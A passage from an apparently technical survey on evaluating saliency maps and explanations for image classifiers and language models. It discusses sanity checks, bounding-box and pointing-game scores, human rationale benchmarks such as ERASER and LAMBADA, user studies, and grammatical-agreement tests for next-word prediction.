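Edges can also come from the structure of the network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a tiny network that slides one three-by-three filter $w$ over a grey picture, applies ReLU, and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

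$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

In a uniform area, the values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with random filters too.

### The dispute over the randomisation checks

Later researchers disputed how much these checks prove. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object first to the way of measuring similarity. A common measure, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

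$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the whole factor is small, which counts as an excellent result. A low similarity can therefore mean that a method responds to the weights, or merely that its maps are noisy. Gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to this.

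Their second objection is that even faithful maps will look partly alike before and after a network is randomised from the top, because the lower layers at first keep their learned weights. If those layers do not respond to some part of the picture, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should score that part near zero both times. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG16 and found that the outline of a fish and the ball and flagstick on a golf course still stood out, while a lake surface and the grass remained irrelevant. In ResNet34, connections that skip over layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, so the outputs remain correlated with the originals.

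Binder and colleagues also ran an erasure test in which they replaced patches of a picture with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the randomisation results. Neither test is conclusive, because the randomisation check uses a damaged network and the erasure test uses damaged pictures. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should respond to the weights, but they object to using the randomisation check to rank methods or as the only reason to discard one.

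*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) traces some of the sanity-check failures to the choice of pictures. In its experiments, each picture contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to predict the shape and another the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, so both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the check.

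Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers cannot explain the bone X-ray, because none of that network's weights were left intact. The result from pictures with several objects offers a better explanation. If a picture has only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. A hit on a photograph with one large dog in the middle is therefore weak evidence that the map has anything to do with the classifier, and many box tests use such pictures.

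### Arguments for leaving human judgement out

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They say that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it. They also reject tests that use human-supplied answers, because a saliency method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human answers introduce expectations about what the model ought to do. A bounding-box score introduces such expectations twice, since a person chose both the label and the location.

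Another way to evaluate explanations is to measure how well people perform a task with their help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the explanations more convincing when the model was right, so they would make better decisions about when to trust it. The system would be useful even though none of its explanations reflected how the model made its predictions.

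Jacovi and Goldberg have no quarrel with measuring plausibility, as long as researchers say that this is what they are measuring. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, a position paper without experiments, go further and argue that plausibility is a poor goal for saliency methods altogether. Their main arguments are these:

- **Trust.** When people explain their decisions to each other, a reasonable explanation usually goes with a reasonable decision. A saliency method that developers have optimised for plausibility gives reasonable-looking maps for wrong predictions as well. Users who do not notice will trust the model too much, and users who do notice may stop trusting it even when it is right.
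- **Understanding.** A heat map on a brain scan marks a region and leaves the doctor to supply the rest: that the region shows tumour enhancement, and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. Moving the marks closer to where a doctor expects them adds none of the missing steps.
- **Performance.** If developers insist on maps that are both faithful and plausible, they force the model to reason as people do, possibly at the cost of accuracy.

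The argument about performance applies only when developers can change the model. If the model is already trained and they are choosing between saliency methods, their choice cannot change how the model computes its predictions. The argument about trust is stronger because it applies to any map that a user sees next to a prediction.

Jin and colleagues prefer explanations that look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system would do very well by that standard. Jin and colleagues can still reject it because they also require explanations to be faithful, but this requires a separate test because human annotations cannot be used to measure faithfulness.

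### Two replies

Sagemüller and Verdier concede that misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. They still expect a useful saliency method to score about as well as existing ones. They argue that high scores from several methods over many pictures indicate that the classifier relies significantly on features of the real objects.

The strength of this evidence depends on the pictures. The centre rule and an edge detector each produce one map per picture, whatever the category, so they cannot point at the elephant when the category is "elephant" and at the zebra when it is "zebra". Zhang and colleagues' difficult pictures, which always contain a second category, therefore give stronger evidence than the full collections. On the difficult pictures from VOC07, their contrastive method with GoogleNet beat the centre rule by almost 30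 points. It is hard to see how a method could do this without picking up something about how the network tells categories apart. But this evidence concerns the network's general behaviour, and a user with a single map of a single photograph cannot infer from a high average that this map is right.

The other reply is that people have to understand explanations to use them. Jin and colleagues report evidence for this from their work with neurosurgeons who used a model to grade brain tumours. The surgeons preferred maps that left out some expected features to maps that included unexpected ones, because the unexpected features were confusing and hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues take this as a reason to add descriptions to heat maps. It could equally be a reason to prefer the more plausible of two equally faithful maps. Either way, we need experiments with people to find out whether a map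 with a good box score helps anyone.

### Do box scores predict usefulness?

Nguyen and colleagues ran such an experiment with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet34 network's label for it, and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or the three training pictures with the same label whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, from Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations, or from a salient-object detector that had no access to the classifier. The photographs came from ImageNet or from a collection of 120 dog breeds, and a third of them contained small alterations designed to fool the network.

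| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dog breeds accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. The salient-object map contains no information about the classifier, so any benefit from it must have come from drawing people's attention to the object or from some other effect of seeing a heat map. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, participants with any of the three kinds of map were 6 to 8 points more accurate than a rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough. With only the label and the confidence, the gain was already 4 points.

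On the dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation maps than with the confidence alone. On the altered dog pictures, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a heat map often marks the main object whether or not the label is right, and that on a dog it may mark a broad area of the body without singling out a feature that identifies the breed. Such a map can score well against a bounding box without helping people notice that the label is wrong.

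The researchers then compared bounding-box scores with human accuracy, image by image, on 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. IoU therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the dog breeds, and for extremal perturbations on both collections, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the map barely overlapped with the object.

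These numbers are weaker evidence against box scores than they appear to be. The 161 participants each made 30 scored decisions, so on average only about two people saw each combination of ImageNet photograph and explanation. An accuracy based on two answers is very noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. All the photographs in this comparison also had correct labels, so "yes" was always the right answer, and the comparison could not show whether better-placed maps help people catch mistakes. The experiment gives no reason to think that box scores predict usefulness, but ruling out a moderate connection would take many more answers per photograph.

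Other experiments on people also had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. In text tasks, highlighted words have helped people answer questions, but another group found that explanations improved results by making people more willing to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating this kind of gain as a sign of faithfulness.

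### What a box score is good for

Box scores suit software whose task is to find things, such as a program that outlines tumours for a doctor. Jin and colleagues accept localisation scores as a measure of such a model's performance. They object only when researchers use the same scores to measure how well a method explains the model, since people don't ask for an explanation merely to learn where something is.

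Developers can also use box scores to choose settings. Sagemüller and Verdier varied the amount of smoothing and found that the pointing-game score was highest at a blur of 7 pixels. Below 5 pixels, many masks preserved the classifier's output suspiciously well, which suggests that they worked by triggering quirks in the classifier instead of keeping the relevant parts of the picture. Sagemüller and Verdier consider the best-scoring settings a reasonable starting point but warn that these may not be the best for explaining the classifier.

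Jin and colleagues suggest using a box score as a substitute for a person's reaction to a saliency map, then checking whether the score correlates with something users need to know. Researchers can compare the score with the correctness of the prediction to find out whether maps could help people spot mistakes. They can also check whether the score is lower for models that have learned a misleading association, to find out whether maps could reveal a bias. These calculations can narrow down the candidates before an experiment with real users, which is slow and expensive.

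Low scores also help identify which images to examine. For example, someone might sort a classifier's correct "sink" predictions by box score and find faucets highlighted in the lowest-scoring images. They could then suspect that the network relies on faucets to recognize sinks, and test this by painting over the faucets.

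## Why a next-word prediction has no bounding box, and what human highlights offer instead

Images can be sorted by box score only because people have already drawn the boxes. For language models, Ding and Koehn call the lack of such annotations the critical challenge. Paying annotators would not solve this alone, because it is often unclear what they should mark.

### The predicted word is not in the text

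The label "dog" names something visible in the photograph, so an annotator only has to draw a rectangle around it. A language model predicts a word that comes after the text it has read, and no part of that text is the thing the word names. The closest equivalent is an earlier occurrence of the same word, which the model may be repeating. When Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) collected human annotations of next-word predictions for *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, they left out passages where the word had already appeared, because it could be trivial to guess.

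Some predictions also depend on knowledge that the text does not contain. After "The capital of Japan is", an annotator can mark "capital" and "Japan", but neither explains why the next word is "Tokyo" and not "Osaka".

Translation is an exception because, unlike ordinary text, it has an original to align with. A translated word usually renders particular words of the original, and people who know both languages can say which ones. Vafa and colleagues used 500 human-labelled alignments between German and English to check explanations of a translation model. In 66 percent of cases, the German word with the highest attention weight, averaged over all layers, was one that people had aligned with the English word. The rate was 63 percent when words were ranked by the length of the gradient and 40 percent when they were ranked by gradient times input.

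Bounding-box tests also assume that a photograph has a correct label, such as "dog", and that the classifier predicted it. But a sentence often has many acceptable next words, and each would need its own annotation.

The number of alternatives also matters. Someone marking the evidence that a film review is favourable has only one other label to consider, so evidence for one label is evidence against the other. A next-word prediction is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and which earlier words count as evidence for it depends on which alternatives it is compared with.

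### "At the polling station people ..."

Ding and Koehn illustrate this with a model that predicts "vote" when given "At the polling station people". The plural subject "people" explains why the model predicts "vote" rather than "votes". But people can also sing, so explaining why it predicts "vote" rather than "sing" requires looking at "polling station".

An example with invented numbers shows how the two reasons interact. Suppose the model gives "vote" a probability of 0.40. If "a woman" replaces "people", the model predicts "votes" instead, and the probability of "vote" falls to 0.01. If "concert hall" replaces "polling station", the model predicts "sing" instead, and the probability of "vote" again falls to 0.01. Each replacement lowers the probability of "vote" by 0.39, so by this measure "people" and "polling station" should get equal credit for the prediction.

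An annotator who may mark only one of the relevant words has to choose arbitrarily, and this choice determines which saliency maps pass. "Station" is a singular noun, so a high score on it counts as a mistake in a test of number agreement but as correct in a test of topic. Letting the annotator mark every relevant word helps little, because only "At" and "the" would remain unmarked, and a map that peaked on a random word would pass 60 percent of the time.

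Ding and Koehn avoid the problem by replacing the model's last layer with one that predicts only "singular" or "plural". Other researchers ask why the model predicted "vote" rather than one named alternative, called a foil.

### A new annotation for every word

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, whereas a language model makes one per token. Vafa and colleagues point out that each of these predictions needs its own rationale, the set of earlier words that explains it. Their example is a news sentence in which the Supreme Court has "rejected a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty". Their method selects "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" as the rationale for "constitutionality". These words would explain "penalty" poorly, since most people would probably mark "death" for that word.

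GPT-2, the language model in the study, reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Someone annotating every prediction in a text of that length would have to consider 523,776 pairs, each made up of a predicted token and an earlier token.

Also, hardly anyone has ever had to justify the next word of a sentence by pointing to earlier ones. Critics and judges do give reasons for their verdicts, so an annotator knows what it means to mark the evidence that a review is favourable. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research that gives reason to be cautious about people's explanations of their own judgments. People may lack direct access to the processes that shaped those judgments, and they can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly changed. An annotator's marks may therefore express a theory about English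 rather than record how the annotator would have guessed the word. A test of plausibility can use such theories, because it concerns what people expect, but only if people hold roughly the same ones.

### Highlights for whole texts

Many human rationales exist for tasks in which a whole text gets a single label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought seven such datasets into a common format. In one, annotators marked the phrases that make a film review favourable or unfavourable. In FEVER, they marked the sentences that support or refute a claim. BoolQ, MultiRC and CoS-E contain questions with marked evidence for the answers. The task in Evidence Inference is to identify what a medical trial found about a treatment, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

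The instructions given to annotators partly determine what counts as evidence. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If the first sentence neither entailed nor contradicted the second, they could mark words only in the second. In that case, a saliency map that peaked on the first sentence would count as wrong because of the dataset designers' rule.

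In three of the datasets (Evidence Inference, BoolQ and the film reviews), the original annotators did not necessarily mark everything that supported the label. DeYoung and colleagues call such rationales sufficient but not comprehensive, and they paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the texts. Marked words make up 7.5 percent of the text in the film reviews originally set aside for validation, and 19.1 percent in 50 reviews with exhaustive annotations. For Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. When a saliency map peaks on an unmarked word in the original data, that word may therefore be good evidence that the annotator did not need.

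Exhaustive marking takes time. Two fluent English speakers, hired at $8.50 an hour, needed five minutes on average for each film review. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes for each trial report, at an average cost of $13. For BoolQ, online workers received $1.50 for a task that took 21 minutes, and DeYoung and colleagues say they had not intended to pay so little.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long next-word annotation would take. A film review in the collection has 774 tokens on average. On average, only half the text comes before a token, so explaining one might take half as long as explaining the review's label. If so, annotating every token in a single review would take about 32 hours.

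### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of words on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Correcting for chance agreement is important because most words are unmarked. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the words would agree on 82 percent of them, but their kappa would be 0.

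DeYoung and colleagues report agreement values from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER, and they describe the agreement as substantial or better. The figures for the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI are inflated because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. Agreement also varies widely between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for MultiRC and 0.31 for CoS-E.

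Even under these conditions, an annotator's marks do not fully match the reference, so we should not expect a saliency map to match it fully either. On BoolQ, individual annotators reached a token F1 of 0.62 against the majority.

### Scoring a map against the highlights

Token F1 is the F-measure from salient-object detection with precision and recall weighted equally, and it counts words instead of pixels. It needs a definite selection of words, so someone has to decide how many of the top-scored words to keep. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that decision. One goes down the list of words from the highest score to the lowest and computes precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ after each word. The area is then approximately

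$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

An invented favourable review includes the line "A dull plot, but the two leads are utterly charming." An annotator marks "leads are utterly charming", four of the ten words. A saliency method ranks the words in the order "charming", "dull", "leads", "plot", "utterly", "two", "but", "are", "the", "A". The marked words are at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 8, where precision is 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8. The average of these, 0.69, is the AUPRC. Two of the top four words are marked, so precision, recall and token F1 at that cutoff are all 0.5. Ranking "are" low reduces the method's score, although the annotator probably marked that word only because it is in the middle of the phrase.

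DeYoung and colleagues also borrow IoU from computer vision to compare whole stretches of text. A selected stretch counts as a match if its IoU with a human-highlighted one exceeds 0.5, and they compute an F1 from the matches. In the example, the top four words form three stretches: "dull plot", "leads" and "charming". The best IoU among them is 1/4, so none match and the IoU F1 is 0.

### What the scores showed

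DeYoung and colleagues scored three kinds of saliency map against the human rationales: attention weights, plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. They also scored random maps. The classifiers combined an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with BERT, a language model from 2018. They replaced BERT with simpler word embeddings for the two datasets with the longest texts.

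| Dataset | Tokens per text | Kappa | Attention AUPRC | Gradient AUPRC | LIME AUPRC | Random AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | – | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 0.62 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.71 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 327 | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 0.73 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
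| CoS-E | 28 | 0.62 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 0.74 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The random baseline matters as much here as the centre rule did for photographs. On CoS-E, the gradient scored 0.585, while random scores achieved 0.594. The gradient also did slightly worse than chance on BoolQ and FEVER.

Attention seems to do very well on the two datasets with the longest texts, but these results may be an artefact. If a method gives nearly every token the same score, the precision-recall curve has only its two end points. The area under a straight line between them is about 0.5, whichever tokens people marked. On Evidence Inference it would be 0.507, almost exactly the reported figure. The classifiers for these two datasets also performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.47 on BoolQ's yes/no questions, so they may have found little evidence for a saliency map to highlight.

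DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness separately by erasing the top-scored words and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. On CoS-E, attention agreed best with people, but erasing its top words lowered the confidence by only 0.080 on average. Erasing LIME's top words lowered it by 0.223, although LIME agreed with people least of the four. But on e-SNLI, LIME came first on both measures.

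The benchmark also includes models whose rationales are faithful by design. In these, one part of the model selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone, so we know which words the prediction used, though not why the first part selected them. One such model learned from film reviews without seeing any human highlights. It predicted the labels well, with an F1 of 0.92, but its selected words had a token F1 of 0.32 and an IoU F1 of 0.012, so it could evidently do the task from words that people had not marked as phrases. When the researchers trained it on the human highlights too, its rationales matched them better by IoU F1, which rose to 0.124, but worse by token F1, which fell to 0.285.

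### The surname that the annotator left out

Poerner and colleagues object that human annotations are expensive, which limits their size and range of subjects, and that they record what people attend to rather than what the model attends to. Their example of the second problem is the surname "Kolstad", which a classifier had probably learned to associate with electronics but the annotator did not mark. Reading the post more carefully would not have helped the annotator, because the reason to mark the name lies in the rest of the collection. Someone annotating a large language model's predictions would have to guess at patterns in a far larger body of text.

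Poerner and colleagues nevertheless used the annotations for comparison. The benchmark, which Mohseni and Ragan published in 2018, covers 188 posts about medicine or electronics, each with one list of relevant words. Poerner and colleagues discarded the 20 to 27 percent of posts that a classifier had labelled wrongly. On the rest they played the pointing game, counting a hit whenever the highest-scored word was on the post's list.

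Gradient times input scored 80 percent with a GRU, a network that reads text one word at a time, but 14 percent with an LSTM, a closely related design. That is not far above the 6 percent for a random word. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 85 percent with the GRU and 74 percent with the LSTM. Since it found listed words in most posts with the same LSTM, the low score looks like a fault in gradient times input. The human lists cannot settle this because they don't show what the LSTM used.

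On the GRU, the length of the gradient scored only 26 percent, far below gradient times input. On the translation alignments, the length had done better. Human annotations therefore don't show which way of combining the entries of an embedding is best in general. With only about 140 posts per network, small differences between methods mean little.

### Asking people to guess the last word

Vafa and colleagues knew of no existing human rationales for language modelling, so they built their own from LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages. People can reliably predict the last word of each passage only if they use both the nearby words and the wider context.

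Their procedure avoids asking anyone to explain a guess. For each passage, one volunteer, the selector, saw the whole text and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the passage's last word. A second volunteer, the predictor, saw these words one at a time, with gaps showing how far apart they were, and made a new guess after each. Predictors never learned whether a guess was right, since that would have told them when to stop changing it. The human rationale was the set of words revealed before the predictor first guessed the correct word or a synonym. If the predictor never did, another one tried.

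They annotated 107 passages in this way, with an average rationale of 6.0 words. A second pair of volunteers worked on 15 percent of the passages, or about 16, and the average kappa was 0.63, close to the lower values in *ERASER*. Some of the agreement came from the procedure itself, because every selector had to start with the word immediately before the missing one.

The saliency methods had to meet a similar standard. Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale as the smallest set $S$ of earlier words from which the model still predicts the same word $y_t$:

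$$\min |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} \, p(y' \mid S) = y_t$$

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so their method, greedy rationalization, adds one word at a time. At each step it adds the word that most increases the probability of $y_t$, and it stops when $y_t$ becomes the model's top prediction. In their example, the method has already chosen "dogs" to explain "bark". Adding "loud" would give "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" would give it only 0.13, so the method adds "loud".

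GPT-2 was trained on continuous text and made odd predictions when words were missing. Given only the word "the" in a position other than the first, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on texts with missing words. The explanations apply to this modified GPT-2 rather than the original, although its predictions on complete texts were no worse.

To get rationales from the other saliency methods, they added words in order of score until the model made the right prediction. The table shows six of the seven methods they compared with the human rationales.

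| Method | Tokens in rationale | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 68.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Greedy rationalization scores highest on both measures, but length explains much of its lead. If a person's rationale has 6 tokens and a method's has 60, the IoU cannot exceed 0.10 and the token F1 cannot exceed 0.18, even if the method includes all 6. If the method's rationale has 18 tokens, the limits are 0.33 and 0.50. Vafa and colleagues report that after the first five tokens, attention averaged over all layers agreed with people better than greedy rationalization did. The table therefore mainly shows that the other methods needed many more words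 before GPT-2 could make the prediction, and it is weak evidence about which method ranks words most plausibly.

Some overlap is built in here too. A transformer such as GPT-2 predicts the next token from its representation of the last token, so every rationale has to include that token, and the selectors also had to include the last word.

The choice of passages limits what we can learn from the experiment. People can guess the target words from clues elsewhere in the story, so these are the predictions for which human highlights make the most sense. Most tokens that a language model predicts are different. For example, a selector would probably struggle to rank 15 words that help someone guess "of". The procedure also records which words are enough for a person. GPT-2 may need other words, or more of them, so a saliency method isn't necessarily at fault when its results differ from the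 human highlights.

### Large language models and their own highlights

Researchers still use the *ERASER* measures, mostly on classifiers. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present a software package that scores eight saliency methods against human rationales for film reviews, e-SNLI and 20,000 social-media posts labelled for hate speech. They tried it on the film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model they had adapted to classify sentiment. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, agreed best with the human highlights, while DeepLIFT did best on their measures of faithfulness. They list the restriction to classification as a limitation.

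A large language model can also produce highlights itself when prompted to list the words that justify its answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such lists with human rationales for four open-weight models. Their tasks included classifying sentiment in English, Danish and Italian, and checking claims about the climate, for which they collected new human annotations. Agreement between the models' highlights and the human ones depended heavily on text length and task difficulty.

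The saliency methods in the same study tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. No annotator would mark a line break as the reason a review is favourable, so such maps will score badly on plausibility. They could still be faithful, since a model may well depend on the layout of its prompt. The "Kolstad" example raised the same problem, but this version can arise with any prompt, because every prompt has a layout.

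Brandl and Eberle also found that the models' own highlights were faithful, meaning that the chosen words contained what the models needed for their correct predictions. Agreement with human highlights would not have shown this, because a model trained on many human explanations may have learned which words people tend to cite and could highlight them regardless of what its answer depended on. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* similarly argues that when a model gives a plausible reason in full sentences, this is evidence that it can produce plausible reasons, not that it has identified the source of its decision.

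Because of such difficulties, some researchers compare explanations without human highlights. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests whether an explanation of one answer helps to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted the answers first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the increase in the percentage of answers it predicted exactly.

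For Llama-3-8B, naming the sentence a saliency method ranked most important raised the score by 16.9 points, while naming the most important token lowered it by 0.3. The model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 24.0 points, but a short justification written after the answer raised it by only 3.2.

Only part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the model that produced it. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of the other two models, it still gained 18.2 points on average, so much of the benefit must have come from information about the passage. The results for single tokens are a bigger problem for saliency maps, because researchers usually score these maps token by token against human rationales, and a token can match a human highlight perfectly while giving a reader almost no information about what the model will do next.

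## Grammatical agreement as the source of expected evidence

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, so one child sleeps but two children sleep. When the subject comes before the verb, it is therefore the word that should decide between "is" and "are", and researchers don't need people to explain their own predictions. Linguists have marked subjects and parts of speech in large collections of text for their own purposes, and parsing programs can do the same for any other text. Like the boxes that people drew for object detection, these annotations give researchers expected evidence without new labelling. However, they cover only the verb's number, not why the model chose that verb over another.

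### Pointing at the subject

Poerner and colleagues used this idea in 2018 on Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had annotated automatically. They trained four small networks to read all the words before a verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Two were a GRU and an LSTM, and the other two were "quasi-recurrent" versions of these (QGRU and QLSTM), which process short windows of words and then carry the results along the sentence. Each network was right on roughly 1.4 million sentences and wrong on about 20,000. The networks predict only number, so they are classifiers rather than language models, and the problem of "vote" and "sing" does not arise.

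They scored the saliency maps with two versions of the pointing game. Under the subject rule, a map gets a hit if its highest-scored word is the verb's subject. Under the number rule, it gets a hit if that word is a noun with the same grammatical number (singular or plural) as the verb the network predicted. For example, the phrase "the link provided by the editor above" is followed by "encourages". If the network predicts a singular verb, a map that peaks on "link" gets a hit under both rules, a map that peaks on "editor" gets a hit only under the number rule, and a map that peaks on "above" gets none.

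They applied the subject rule only to correct predictions. The number rule also works for incorrect predictions, because when a network wrongly predicts a plural verb, some plural noun presumably caused the error.

The method that did best overall, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the network's raw score for the predicted class and passes it backwards. Each artificial neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

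$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. The full formula adds a bias term and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Excitation Backprop follows a similar rule but ignores negative weights, whereas LRP lets a word count against the prediction. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline input, here all-zero embeddings.

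| Method | Subject rule, GRU (%) | QGRU (%) | LSTM (%) | QLSTM (%) | Number rule on wrong predictions, all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 90 | 90 | 86 | 91 | 52–63 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 90 | 85 | 91 | 52–63 |
| Erasure of single words | 91 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 44–50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 90 | 87 | 78 | 84 | 46–54 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 62 | 73 | 56 | 34–46 |
| LIMSSE | 62 | 62 | 67 | 63 | 52–55 |
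| Gradient length | 48 | 23 | 63 | 19 | 9–19 |
| Always the last word | 66 | 67 | 66 | 67 | 21–27 |
| Random word | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 12–13 |

Always choosing the last word before the verb scores about 66 percent, because the subject comes directly before the verb in two thirds of these sentences. Like the centre rule for photographs, this rule is a baseline, here for judging LRP's 86 to 91 percent. Even if LRP got all the easy sentences right with the GRU, it must also have found the subject in about 70 percent of the others, so a preference for recent words does not fully explain its score. Gradient times input does worse than the last-word rule with both quasi-recurrent networks.

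LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME. It learns its scores from the network's outputs on random stretches of one to six words, so it cannot capture a verb's dependence on a noun ten words earlier. In one long sentence it highlighted singular nouns throughout, whether or not they were related to the verb. The same method performed best in their other test, which used documents stitched together from different sources, so a ranking from one kind of task does not hold for another.

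Poerner and colleagues also point out a flaw in the expected evidence. In "few if any events in history", the subject of the upcoming verb "are" is "events", but "few" signals the plural just as well. A map that peaks on "few" counts as a miss under both rules. They conclude that one should not take the absolute scores too seriously, but that comparisons between methods remain valid. This holds only if the flaw lowers every method's score by about the same amount. If a network relies on words like "few", a method that shows this loses points relative to one that happens to favour nouns. Differences as large as the one between LRP and the length of the gradient would remain after correcting for this, but smaller ones might not.

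### Cues and attractors

Ding and Koehn extended the test to full language models, and to pronouns as well as verbs. They drop the requirement that the map should peak on the subject. Instead, they sort the nouns before the verb into two sets. The cues, $C$, have the same number as the correct verb, and the attractors, $A$, have the other number. If the model predicts the correct number, a map passes when its highest-scored cue beats its highest-scored attractor:

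$$\max_{w \in C} \text{score}(w) > \max_{w \in A} \text{score}(w)$$

If the model predicts the wrong number, the inequality is reversed, because a plausible explanation of a mistake should point to a noun that could have caused it. For pronouns, the cues are nouns whose gender matches the pronoun's, and the attractors are nouns of the other gender.

Ding and Koehn count both "U.S." and "Europe" as attractors in "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". Linguists usually define attractors more narrowly. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of how language models track grammatical number, uses the word only for nouns that come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. By that definition, "Europe" is an attractor but "U.S." is not, because it comes before the subject, "companies".

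Their cues also include words other than the subject. In one newspaper sentence from their data, a plural verb follows "Canada's restrictions on exports of Pacific salmon and herring". The subject is "restrictions", but "exports" is also plural, so a map that peaks on "exports" passes. Some sentences are harder to pass than others. The full version of this one contains two cues and a dozen attractors, so a random map would pass only about one time in seven, compared with one time in three for "U.S. companies".

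### A probe in place of the output layer

The problem of "vote" returns with a full language model, since an agreement test would penalize a saliency map for marking "polling station" as important. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a linear layer, called a probe, that has only two outputs, such as singular and plural. They trained the probes on Wikipedia text, using the grammatical number of each present-tense verb (or of "was" and "were") as the right answer, and left all the other layers unchanged.

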